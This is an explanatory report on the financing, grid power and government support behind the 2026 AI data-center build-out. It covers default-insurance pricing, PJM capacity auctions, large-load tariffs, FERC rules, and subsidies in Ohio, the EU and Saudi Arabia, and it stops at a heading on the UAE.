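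If insuring debt against default costs 3% of the debt a year, and lenders typically recover 40% after a default, the seller of the insurance breaks even when the chance of default is 5% a year, or about 23% over five years. CoreWeave's debt would cost much more to insure. Its unsecured bonds yielded roughly 14% to 15% in the autumn. If a safe bond paid 5%, insuring CoreWeave's debt should cost around 9% to 10% a year, which implies about a 16% chance of default each year at the same recovery rate.

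Insurance prices usually overstate the chance of default, so these percentages are not forecasts. Sellers charge enough to cover expected losses plus a reward for taking the risk. Banks that have lent a lot to Oracle also buy insurance, and if few investors want to sell it, the price rises without any change in Oracle's business. The prices do show how much a lender must pay to get rid of the risk. That affects construction directly, because a lender facing a higher cost will charge Oracle more or lend it less.

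### What a bust would do to the economy

The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centers has so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Including the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. The first figure is small compared with the sums spent because most of the money goes to imports, such as chips made in Taiwan, which do not count as US output.

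Van Nieuwerburgh made a much stronger claim in Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma*, published in July 2026: "We’d basically be in a recession right now without data centers." According to the same article, AI infrastructure investment was driving nearly all US growth by late 2025. The two economists probably differ mainly over imports and over what workers and investors would have done without the build-out. Furman's lower estimate better indicates how much US output would disappear if construction stopped, because foreign suppliers would bear a large share of the lost sales.

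Falling share prices could harm the economy more than a construction slump. A common rule of thumb is that households cut spending by about three cents for every dollar of wealth they lose. If Americans owned all the shares, the $4.2 trillion loss would lower spending by about $126 billion, or 0.4% of GDP. Hepp's figure of $10 trillion to $14 trillion would lower it by $300 billion to $420 billion, or around 1%. The actual effects would be smaller because foreigners own some of the shares. Even so, a loss on Hepp's scale, together with a construction slump and cautious lenders, could plausibly cause a recession.

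### Railways, fiber and chips

Investors have overbuilt useful infrastructure before. In the 1840s, British railway companies sold shares for a small deposit and called for the rest as construction went on. Economic historians put railway investment at roughly 7% of Britain's GDP in 1847. By 1850 railway shares had lost about two-thirds of their peak value, and many middle-class shareholders had been forced to keep paying installments as their shares fell. Hyperscalers have signed leases that they have not yet begun to pay, and like the railway installments, those payments can come due after investors have lost their enthusiasm. But by 1850 Britain also had about 6,000 miles of railway, roughly three times as much as in 1843, and trains still run on many of those routes.

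US telecom companies relied more on debt. In the late 1990s, new carriers sold bonds to lay fiber-optic cable, and equipment makers such as Lucent lent their customers money to buy from them. Internet traffic grew fast, but capacity grew much faster. Global Crossing went bankrupt in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt, and a new investor later bought a majority stake for $250 million. Shareholders in the failed carriers lost almost everything, and bondholders and equipment makers lost heavily. The fiber later carried streaming video and cloud computing traffic for companies that had not paid to lay it. The US had only a mild recession in 2001, and its large banks survived.

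The Fed compared the hyperscalers' build-out with that telecom boom, which it dates from 1995. Barr said the hyperscalers had not yet passed the telecom companies in cumulative investment or borrowing. Strong cash flow had also reduced their need to borrow until 2026. Amazon or Google could lose a lot on AI and still have a profitable business, whereas a bankrupt carrier had little besides its network.

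The claim that the AI boom is the largest in US history depends on spending that has not happened yet. Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment to average 3.63% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, compared with 2.2% for US railways from 1870 to 1890 and 1.1% for the internet and fiber boom, according to 许, in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%*. Van Nieuwerburgh's July estimate was only 2.8%, and Epoch AI put actual spending at 1.4% in early 2026.

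An AI bust would leave less behind than the railway and fiber busts did. A railway that ran half empty in 1850 could still make money in 1870. The buildings and power equipment on an AI campus can last for decades, like track and fiber, but they make up only about a third of its cost. Most of the rest goes into chips, which lose most of their earning power within four years even if they sit idle.

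Because chips have short lives, an AI bust might waste more of the original investment than the telecom bust did, but the oversupply should end sooner. Unused fiber did not wear out, so it kept prices low for years. A glut of chips would shrink as owners retired old ones and stopped buying replacements.

### What regulators can see, and the argument over a rescue

The Fed knows more about banks than about private credit funds, and US states supervise life insurers. The Fed tests large banks' exposures every year, and its chair, Kevin Warsh, said in November that staff had begun modeling AI scenarios ranging from a growth boom to a disappointment. Regulators could require banks to hold more capital against AI loans, but that might push more of the lending to the funds regulators know least about. International bodies can do little more than warn. The chair of the Financial Stability Board,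 Andrew Bailey, warned about high AI valuations in an August letter, according to SiliconANGLE's *Bank of England governor warns of AI-related financial system risks* (2026).

Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call the build-out a systemic risk. He notes that no single framework connects the users of computing power to the assets and the investors who finance them, and he recommends fuller disclosure of lease options and residual value guarantees. Such disclosure would cost little compared with the sums involved, and it would address Barr's concern that investors cannot tell who would bear the losses.

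The Fed could make emergency loans in a crisis, but since 2010 US law has required such lending programs to be open to a broad group of borrowers, exclude insolvent ones and have the Treasury's approval. The Fed could use these powers to steady the whole bond market, as it did in 2020, but not to rescue OpenAI or CoreWeave alone, which would probably require Congress to act.

Feeley (2026), in *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, expects the government to end up with the risk anyway. Alex Karp, the head of the software company Palantir, has argued that AI developers' liabilities are too large for private markets and that the developers should ask to be nationalized. Feeley extends this argument to the debt behind the data centers. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal backstop in November 2025 but quickly withdrew it, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks,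 ruled out a bailout.

The comparison with Fannie Mae is weak at the build-out's present scale. When the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, they backed about $5 trillion of mortgages, and their collapse would have stopped much of the country's home lending. The credit losses in Hepp's test are far smaller, and many would fall on investors who accepted the risk in return for higher interest. If lenders came to expect a rescue, they would charge weak borrowers less, and the build-out would become riskier.

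A government might still want to keep particular data centers running, for example because its military uses them. It could do that without repaying the lenders, since a site can keep operating through a bankruptcy and a new owner can buy it for less than it cost to build.

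## Where does the electricity come from, and who pays for the grid?

When a data center fails, the utility's other customers can lose money, as can the lenders. The utility may have built a substation, a transmission line or even a power plant for the data center, and utilities recover such costs from their customers over decades. Other customers' bills therefore depend partly on what the data center's owner agreed to pay and how long it remains a customer.

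Most data centers draw on the same power plants as everyone else. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that natural gas supplies over 40% of the electricity US data centers use. Renewables, nuclear and coal supply most of the rest. Worldwide, coal is the largest source, at about 30%.

### From request to connection

Much of the evidence on costs comes from PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market for 67 million people in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, DC. PJM does not handle requests to connect data centers, however. As PJM (2025) told federal regulators, local utilities and transmission owners do that. The process usually has four steps:

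1. The developer asks for a certain amount of power at a particular site, pays for a study and shows that it controls the land.
2. The utility's engineers add the site to a computer model of the grid. They check whether anything would overload on the hottest and coldest days, including when a nearby line is out of service.
3. The engineers work out which upgrades would prevent an overload, and the developer and the utility sign an agreement on cost and schedule.
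4. The utility orders the equipment, builds the connection and switches the site on, often in stages.

Requests form a queue because each study depends on the projects ahead of it. If one project drops out, engineers may have to repeat the studies for the projects behind it.

| Step or asset | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Large data center | Two to three years, or less for the fastest |
| Grid study for a large user | Several months to more than a year |
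| Large transformer | Two to three years from order |
| Large connection in a crowded area, such as northern Virginia | Up to seven years |
| New transmission line | Four to eight years in advanced economies (IEA) |
| Large gas turbine | Often five years or more from order |
| New US power plant, from grid request to operation | Nearly five years for plants finished in 2023 |
| New nuclear reactor | About ten years of construction for each of the two newest at Vogtle, in Georgia |

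Some of these periods overlap, and no site needs everything on the list. But a developer that can finish a campus in two years may have to wait several more for power. In November 2026 PJM proposed studying large users and new power plants in a single one-year review, as Howland (2026) reports in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. That would help with the queue, but it would not speed up deliveries of transformers and turbines.

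### How much electricity data centers use

Data centers used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and are projected to use 6.7% to 12% by 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI, which cites a December 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The table gives the amounts in terawatt-hours (TWh). A constant load of one gigawatt uses 8.76 TWh in a year.

| Forecaster | Area | Recent use | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
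| Lawrence Berkeley | United States | 176 TWh in 2023 | 325 to 580 TWh in 2028 |
| IEA, April 2025 | United States | About 180 TWh in 2024 | About 420 TWh in 2030 |
| IEA, April 2025 | World | 415 TWh in 2024, or 1.5% of all electricity | 945 TWh in 2030, or almost 3% |
| IEA, April 2025 | World | | 700 to 1,700 TWh in 2035 |

Lawrence Berkeley's range is wide mainly because nobody knew how many AI chips companies would install, how hard they would run them or how much cooling the chips would need. The IEA's range also depends on how fast people adopt AI and whether the grid can keep up.

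Forecasters also disagree about the effect of efficiency. Some expect total energy use to level off because better chips and models use less energy per task. Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plateau That Never Comes* that cheaper computing encourages companies to put AI into more products, which can cancel out the savings. They note that global demand in 2030 is well above its 2020 level in almost all plausible scenarios. Even the IEA's lowest figure for 2035 is about 70% above use in 2024.

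The official forecasts now look low for the United States. Epoch AI's trend implies that US AI data centers alone will need 100 GW by 2030. If they used 70% of that on average, they would consume about 610 TWh a year, almost 50% more than the IEA expects for all US data centers. The IEA published its forecast before the hyperscalers sharply increased their budgets in 2026. However, the delays in the first table could make growth slower than Epoch AI's trend implies.

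### What PJM's auction costs

A grid needs enough power plants to meet demand on the worst days of the year, even if some of them stand idle the rest of the time. PJM pays for this through a capacity auction. Plant owners state the price at which they will promise to be available, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until it has enough capacity. The last offer it accepts sets the price paid to every plant it selects, so a small increase in expected demand can raise the price of every megawatt.

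PJM held its latest auction in July 2026, for the year starting in June 2028. The price reached the maximum that regulators allow, $325 per megawatt per day, according to PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Four auctions earlier it was $28.92. PJM still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target, which is to run out of power no more than about once in ten years. Its reserves will be 14.7% of expected peak demand instead of the 20% it wanted. PJM says the shortfall increases risk but does not necessarily mean there will be blackouts.

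A higher price would have done little to close the gap, according to PJM's simulation of the auction without the price cap. The price rose to about $555 in most of the region and the total cost rose from $16.4 billion to $29.7 billion, but the auction secured only 77 more megawatts. Almost every available plant had already sold its capacity, and developers could not build many new plants in the 23 months before the capacity was due. Higher prices might still persuade investors to build plants for later years, so the simulation does not show whether the cap is wise.

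PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculates how much data centers add to capacity costs by estimating what capacity would have cost without them. Its president, Joseph Bowring, attributed $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38%, to data centers. Over the last four auctions, the total was $29.4 billion, or 46%, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). These amounts include the effect of data centers that PJM expects but that are not yet finished.

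If a household needs 3 kilowatts of capacity and its supplier passes on the full auction price, the household pays about $30 a month at $325, compared with less than $3 at the old price. If data centers account for 38% of the new charge, they add about $11 a month to this household's bill. Many households pay less because their utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts. The latest price was slightly below the previous one, so the auction should not cause another jump in bills in June 2028.

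SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) say that bills in the region have risen about 20%, mainly because of how PJM designs its auctions and models supply and demand. They rebuilt PJM's reliability model and estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. Both explanations can be partly right. If PJM asked for too much capacity, data center demand would have raised prices more than necessary, but the error would have cost much less without that demand.

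### Requests that never become data centers

A developer may not know which utility can supply power first, so it applies to several. If it applies to three utilities for one 500-megawatt data center, their forecasts could together show 1,500 megawatts of new demand. Other applicants have no tenant or financing and hope to sell a site once it has a place in the queue.

The total capacity requested can be implausibly large. By late 2025, large users had asked to connect more than 220 GW to the main Texas grid, whose record peak demand was about 85 GW. Utilities discount the requests because they know many will fail, but they have little past data for estimating how large the discount should be.

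After the July auction, PJM planned a special purchase of about 6,800 megawatts of capacity to fill the shortfall. Howland (2026) reports in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that utilities then lowered their forecasts of demand from large users, and that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said PJM might need as little as 630 megawatts. The difference between the two figures is about 4% of the capacity PJM needs, so a modest forecasting error can create or remove almost the whole shortage.

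These forecasts go straight into the auctions, and customers pay for the result whether or not the data centers appear. The uncertainty may also keep supply down. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) argues that investors hesitate to build power plants because they cannot tell how fast data centers will grow or how PJM will change its rules. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reports PJM's forecast that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038. A power plant built to serve that growth would be a very poor investment if the growth did not happen.

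### A large-load tariff in Ohio

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms that a utility applies to very big customers. AEP Ohio, the utility around Columbus, stopped accepting new data centers in 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity. In July 2025, state regulators approved a tariff for new data centers larger than 25 megawatts. Each must:

- show that it can afford its commitments;
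- pay for at least 85% of the capacity it signed up for, even if it uses less, for up to 12 years, including a ramp-up period of up to four years;
- pay an exit fee if it cancels the project or cannot meet its obligations.

If a data center contracts for 500 megawatts, its minimum payment is based on 425 megawatts. At grid charges of $10 per kilowatt per month (a round number for illustration), the minimum is $4.25 million a month, or $51 million a year. If the customer leaves after five years, seven years of minimum payments remain, totaling $357 million. An exit fee equal to three years of minimum payments, which is common in such tariffs, would be $153 million.

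The yearly minimum fee is small for a company that builds its data center. At New Carlisle's cost of about $32 million per megawatt, a 500-megawatt campus costs $16 billion, and the fee is about 0.3% of that. But it is a lot of money for a speculator who holds only an option on land. After the tariff took effect, data center requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW. Some real projects may have gone elsewhere, but a drop this large suggests that many applicants were never very committed.

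### Federal and Texas rules

In the United States, states regulate sales of electricity to final customers, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale markets. Large data centers affect both areas, which has made it hard to write rules for connecting them to the grid.

On June 18, 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators it regulates to justify their rules for large electricity users or change them. It asked for faster studies, clearer rules for sites with their own generators, protection against shifting costs to other customers, and new kinds of service for customers that can cut their use. FERC (2026) suggested defining a large user as a new commercial or industrial customer that needs at least 50 megawatts at one site. According to White & Case, large users would have to sign agreements guaranteeing a minimum contribution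 to transmission costs.

None of this has changed the rules yet. The orders do not themselves alter any tariff, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Patel (2026) reports in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* that five operators have now proposed reforms. The sixth is presumably New York's, which Day Pitney reports was planning to file around March 2027. Supporters and opponents have until about December 15 to respond to the November proposals, and FERC must then decide. RMI, an energy research group, notes that the orders do not cover utilities outside these regions.

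PJM asked FERC to let it cut off large new users before other customers in a shortage if those users had not brought matching new generation. The plan would have applied to users that connected after June 1, 2027, according to POWER Magazine. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*).

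FERC also approved only part of PJM's plan for the special capacity purchase, mainly because of how the plan would have divided the costs. PJM delayed the purchase (Howland, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*, 2026). The Department of Energy urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and infrastructure they need (*Energy Department Supports FERC's Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*, 2026). Under its amended plan, PJM would charge large users for the purchase and start buying on March 1, 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal*, 2026).

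Texas can act faster because its main grid is largely outside FERC's authority. A 2025 state law, Senate Bill 6, requires new users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose similar connection requests elsewhere in the state, and lets the grid operator make them cut their use in an emergency. In September 2026 the state utility commission adopted softer connection rules than it had proposed in March. *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection* (DiGangi, 2026) reports that the commission dropped a non-refundable fee and gave projects longer to start drawing power. Both changes help serious projects survive delays, but they also make it easier for speculative ones to hold their place in the queue.

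### Gas on site, nuclear contracts and flexible demand

A developer that cannot wait for the grid can generate its own power. Large turbines are scarce, but smaller gas engines and fuel cells are available sooner. In 2025 Bloom Energy said it could supply fuel cells for a whole Oracle data center within 90 days. But as Project Jupiter shows, fast delivery only helps if the site also has a gas pipeline and an air permit. A site without a strong grid connection also needs spare generators for when others break down, and its electricity costs depend on the price of gas for as long as it runs.

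Nuclear plants run day and night, as data centers do, and emit no carbon dioxide while running. But a contract with an existing plant adds no new electricity. In 2024 the owner of the 2,520-megawatt Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania wanted to supply up to 480 megawatts to a data center next door. FERC voted two to one to reject the necessary changes to the plant's grid agreement, according to JD Supra's *The Grid Supporting the Cloud*. One worry was that the data center would rely on the grid for backup without paying its share. The owner later agreed to supply Amazon through the grid instead.

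Restarting a closed reactor adds supply, and Microsoft has a 20-year contract to buy power from one at Three Mile Island with a capacity of about 835 megawatts. But very few closed reactors are in good enough condition to restart, and new reactors will arrive too late for most of the data centers now under construction.

In December 2025, FERC told PJM to offer more choices to data centers that share a site with a power plant. Mondaq's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM* describes four. A customer can buy full grid service, take interruptible service until upgrades are ready, reserve a fixed amount of grid power, or use whatever power is available. A 500-megawatt site with 400 megawatts of its own generation could choose to reserve just the remaining 100 megawatts from the grid, and PJM would buy capacity for only that amount. The site would face a penalty if it took more.

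The quickest way to find power may be to use less of it at the right moments. Grids have spare capacity most of the year because they are built for a few peak hours. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University studied 22 grid regions that cover about 95% of US peak demand. They asked how much constant new demand the regions could serve without exceeding their past seasonal peaks, if the new users cut back when necessary:

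| Share of its yearly electricity each new user gives up | New demand the grids could serve |
|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 98 GW |
| 1% | 126 GW |

Cutting a data center's annual electricity use by 0.25% is equivalent to about 22 hours a year at zero power. Most cuts would be partial, so they would be spread over about 85 hours. Losing 0.25% of a year's computing would cost about $17 million per gigawatt at the rate in OpenAI's contract with Oracle, which is roughly $6.7 billion a year per gigawatt. That is less than one day's payments. A developer that could connect even a few weeks earlier by agreeing to such cuts should almost always accept.

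The Duke figures are an upper estimate of what is practical. The study did not model limits on transmission lines, which matter a lot because data centers cluster in places like northern Virginia. It also assumed that new users would reliably cut back when asked and that existing plants would be available. The spare capacity can be used only once, so the first 76 GW of flexible data centers would take up most of what is easy to add.

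There is some evidence that AI data centers can temporarily cut their power use. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, the start-up Emerald AI reduced the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or pausing less urgent work, while keeping jobs within agreed performance limits. A gigawatt campus handling customer requests in real time would have less work to postpone, but it could send some requests to other regions or use batteries.

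A bigger obstacle may be that grid operators seldom reward flexibility. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* reports that only a handful have properly introduced services that let customers connect sooner or more cheaply if they accept cuts to their power supply. FERC's June orders should push the others to introduce them.

### Do data centers raise other people's bills?

A new customer can lower everyone else's bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 TWh, so fixed costs average 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data center then buys another 2.5 TWh. If serving it adds $100 million a year of fixed costs, the average falls to 8.8 cents. If it adds $400 million, the average rises to 11.2 cents. The break-even point is $250 million if everyone pays the same rate.

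Good evidence from recent years supports the case for lower bills. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity demand grew faster from 2019 to 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. Many utilities had spare capacity then and could sell more power without building much. The study cannot show what happens once that capacity is gone.

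Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In 2024, its legislature's research agency concluded that data centers were paying their share of costs under existing rates, but it expected their growth to raise generation and transmission costs for everyone. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion Energy could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month, not counting inflation.

There is good evidence that data centers are raising electricity bills in PJM now, though this does not hold as a general rule. Supply in PJM is short, new supply is slow to build, and all customers pay the higher auction price. Making a data center pay for its own substation doesn't prevent this, because its largest effect on bills comes through the market price.

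In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others promised at the White House to protect consumers from such increases. Bowring thinks they cannot keep that promise under PJM's current rules. He proposes that data centers contract for their own new generating capacity, and that PJM hold separate auctions, with 15-year contracts, for those that cannot. Households would then no longer compete with data centers for the same capacity. This would be the most direct remedy, but it could be expensive for data centers, and slow, since new plants take years to build.

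### If the site closes early

Utilities usually spread the cost of lines and substations over about 40 years, while the AEP Ohio contract lasts at most 12. Suppose the utility in the earlier example spent $500 million on shared equipment for its 500-megawatt customer. If the customer left after five years, the utility would still have about $437 million to recover, which the $153 million exit fee would reduce to about $285 million. If the customer left on schedule after 12 years, it would owe no exit fee, and the utility would still have $350 million to recover.

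The utility would first look for another customer. If it found none, it would ask state regulators to let it recover the money from its other customers. Regulators could refuse and leave the loss with shareholders, but they often allow spending that seemed reasonable at the time. Other customers would still benefit somewhat if the line also made the local grid more reliable.

Who bears the loss also depends on how the site gets its power. If the data center closed, the owner of an on-site gas plant, or its lenders, would lose money, and households would owe nothing. A nuclear plant could sell its output to other buyers. PJM's amended plan for its special capacity purchase changes the credit requirements and exit duties of the companies that buy power for customers. ICF, a consultancy, thinks the plan now poses less risk to utilities.

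A single data center closure would probably do little harm while power is scarce, because another developer would want the grid connection. If the whole industry cut back at once, utilities would struggle to find new customers, and some departing customers might be unable to pay their exit fees.

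## What do governments do to promote, fund or steer construction?

Other electricity customers can end up paying for a data center through their bills without anyone deciding that they should. Governments also support data centers deliberately by speeding up permits, leasing out public land, waiving taxes, lending money, buying computing power in advance, owning AI companies, and bargaining with other governments over chips and investment.

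### Permits and federal land

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered federal agencies to lease sites for large AI data centers. Developers would have to pay the full cost, bring new clean power, meet security standards, and evaluate the national security implications of the models they developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July and replaced it with one that gives developers more support and imposes fewer requirements.

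A project qualifies under Trump's order if it costs more than $500 million, adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, matters for national security or receives a special designation, according to the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's fact sheet *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). These thresholds are low, since $500 million buys only 16 megawatts at New Carlisle's cost per megawatt. Qualifying projects can get faster permits, loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, which are promises to buy what a project produces (Columbia Law School's *President Trump Orders Expedited Permitting for Data Centers*).

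The day after the order, the Energy Department named four of its own sites for AI data centers: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Old nuclear sites like these have plenty of land and often strong transmission lines nearby. The government contributes the land, and private developers pay for the buildings.

Congress has also passed a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. The Altoona Mirror's *Trump signs energy permits bill* (2026) reports that it had support from both parties. A law is much harder to undo than an order, as the fate of Biden's order shows. The law is also meant to keep new AI data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills. That will be difficult in places like PJM, where data centers affect bills mainly through the price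 of capacity.

Faster federal permits help less than the announcements suggest, because most AI data centers are on private land and depend mainly on state and local permits. Project Jupiter, for example, depends mainly on state and local authorities to approve its pipeline route and issue its air permit.

### What tax exemptions cost

The largest US subsidy for data centers is probably the sales tax exemption, which more than 30 states offered by 2025. It usually covers servers and often cooling and power equipment. At a tax rate of 6%, exempting $27 billion of IT equipment saves the owner of a one-gigawatt campus about $1.6 billion. The owner can save a similar amount each time it replaces the chips while the exemption lasts.

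Few states limit the total value of their exemptions, so the cost can grow much faster than legislators expected. Texas raised its estimate of the 2025 cost from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years, according to Good Jobs First, a group that tracks and criticizes corporate subsidies. The group counted at least ten states that were losing more than $100 million a year in tax revenue. Virginia's exemption was worth about $928 million to data centers in fiscal 2023 and roughly $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025.

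Virginia has also done the most careful evaluation. Its legislature's research agency, JLARC, estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment that received the exemption would not have come to the state without it. In 2024 JLARC found that the exemption returned about 48 cents of state revenue for each dollar given up. It also estimated that the industry supported about 74,000 jobs in the state, counting suppliers and the businesses where workers spend their wages. After subtracting the returned revenue, the 2023 exemption cost roughly $6,500 per job, which is reasonable. But most of those jobs depended on continued construction, and a typical finished data center employed only about 50 people.

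The 90% estimate is surprisingly high. Timothy Bartik, an economist who reviewed research on business incentives in general, estimated that they change between 2% and 25% of decisions. Data centers may well be more responsive than factories because they can serve customers from almost anywhere and spend so much on taxable equipment. Even so, part of Virginia's gain is investment that other states lose. If every state dropped its exemption at once, most of the data centers would probably still be built in the United States, and the states would keep the tax revenue.

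### Public money at Portsmouth

The campus that OpenAI has leased from SB Energy in southern Ohio has several kinds of government support. It is at and around the government's old Portsmouth uranium plant in Pike County, and *OpenAI joins data center venture at former nuclear enrichment site* (Shillcock, 2026) lists the Energy Department as a partner.

The money for its main power plant is supposed to come from a trade deal. Japan promised to invest $550 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and Trump announced the first projects in February 2026. The 9.2 GW gas plant at Portsmouth accounts for $33 billion of the $36 billion in that first group, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *Trump Announces Largest-Ever U.S. Gas-Fired Plant Coming to Ohio* (2026). Under the deal's general terms, the two governments split a project's profits equally until Japan has received an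 agreed amount, after which the United States takes 90%.

As of early December, the parties had not signed the government funding agreement for SB Energy's power plants, which Cape Fear Advisors lists among the projects still waiting. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM plans to study SoftBank’s Ohio AI project under state agreement approach* that PJM was planning in October to study a version with about 10 GW of data center demand and 10.2 GW of gas plants. Analysts interviewed in *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed* (Gearino, 2026) saw more potential pitfalls than promise. Timing is one problem, because buyers face a long wait for large turbines and the first part of the campus is due to open in 2028.

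Local support is also unsettled. On November 18, Pike County (2026) published proposed terms for public comment, before any final agreement with SB Energy:

| Payment by SB Energy | Amount | Timing and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| In place of property tax | $1.5 billion | $120 million by September 2029, the rest over 15 years as buildings operate |
| Upfront payments to local governments | $300 million | In three parts, and only if a new port authority exempts construction materials from sales tax |
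| Guaranteed minimum in place of local sales tax | $1.5 billion to $2.25 billion | Over 15 years, with conditions still under discussion |

These totals assume that SB Energy builds all 17 planned data centers. In return for the first payment, each building would be fully exempt from property tax for 15 years. The payment is about $5.9 million per building per year, which would be the tax on a $390 million building if the normal rate were 1.5%. But ten gigawatts spread over 17 buildings is nearly 600 megawatts each, and a shell of that size would cost at least $4.7 billion at Cleary Gottlieb's prices. Even if the county could tax only a tenth of that as real estate, SB Energy would pay less than the normal tax.

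The county would get none of this money if the campus went elsewhere, but a developer planning a huge power plant next door can't easily leave. SB Energy expects the campus to create about 2,500 permanent jobs paying $110,000 on average. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, a 10 GW campus would come to about $320 billion, or $128 million per permanent job. That is a very expensive way to create jobs, but most of the money is private, and 2,500 well-paid jobs would still transform a county of about 27,000 people.

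### Europe's promise to buy compute

The European Union is trying to get AI data centers built by promising to be a customer. On July 30, 2026, it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", large computing centers for training AI (Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026)). It had planned fewer sites but raised the number after strong interest in an earlier round, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*.

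*The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the European digital policy group Open Future, explains how the gigafactories are funded. A group of private companies finances and builds each site, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion, and the EU and member states commit in advance to buying computing time. The EU can commit up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its commitment.

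Suppose a gigafactory costs €4.5 billion, of which €3 billion is computing equipment. The EU could commit up to €510 million and the states would add at least as much, giving the owners about €1 billion of guaranteed sales. The owners could borrow against this guarantee, much as TeraWulf did with Google's backstop. The public would pay only once the computing power was available, so the owners and their lenders would bear the risk of delays.

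News reports gave very different totals for public funding. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) says the EU is offering €10 billion, while *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that only about €1 billion was committed. The €10 billion seems to include €1 billion from the current EU budget, €4 billion that depends on a budget not yet adopted, and matching money from member states. Private investors would provide the remaining €20 billion of the €30 billion program. At the full 17%, the committed €1 billion would cover only about two sites like the one in the example, although the first phase of each site may be smaller.

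The private groups will own the chips, which will mostly be American. Public authorities get a share of the computing time, and the owners can sell the rest to customers anywhere in the world. No gigafactory exists yet. Bidders must show that they can find customers, and they may use American hyperscalers to do so. Services these companies provide from the sites may be exempt from the EU's sovereignty conditions. Open Future rightly sees a contradiction, because the program could support the companies Europe wants to depend on less. But a gigafactory without customers would not make Europe independent either, and the EU requires bidders who start with a few large customers to plan how to attract more European ones.

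### State ownership in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia owns its main AI company, Humain, through the state's Public Investment Fund (51%) and the state-controlled oil company Aramco (49%). In November 2026 another state body, the National Infrastructure Fund, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Because the state is on both sides of the loan, the deal shows little about whether private lenders would take the risk.

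Saudi Arabia's financing for Humain includes a loan of up to $293 million for about 25 megawatts of chips, and up to $373 million for substations, transmission lines and grid connections that could support 1 GW (Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026)). Financing the grid first makes sense because the equipment will last for decades and can serve any later chips. The chip loan comes to about $12 million per megawatt, less than half of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate for IT equipment, so Humain presumably needs other funding for the rest.

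Humain buys chips and sells computing power to customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. Some of its capacity, which uses chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, was running by August 2026 (Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*). The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that Humain announced another 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems in October, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed US customer. Humain has also begun building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

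All of this is small compared with Humain's target of 3 GW by 2030, which would cost nearly $100 billion at New Carlisle's prices. A state with oil income can keep paying for construction through a slump that would force a private company to stop, but Saudi taxpayers and citizens would bear the loss if customers never came.

### What the UAE gave for its chips

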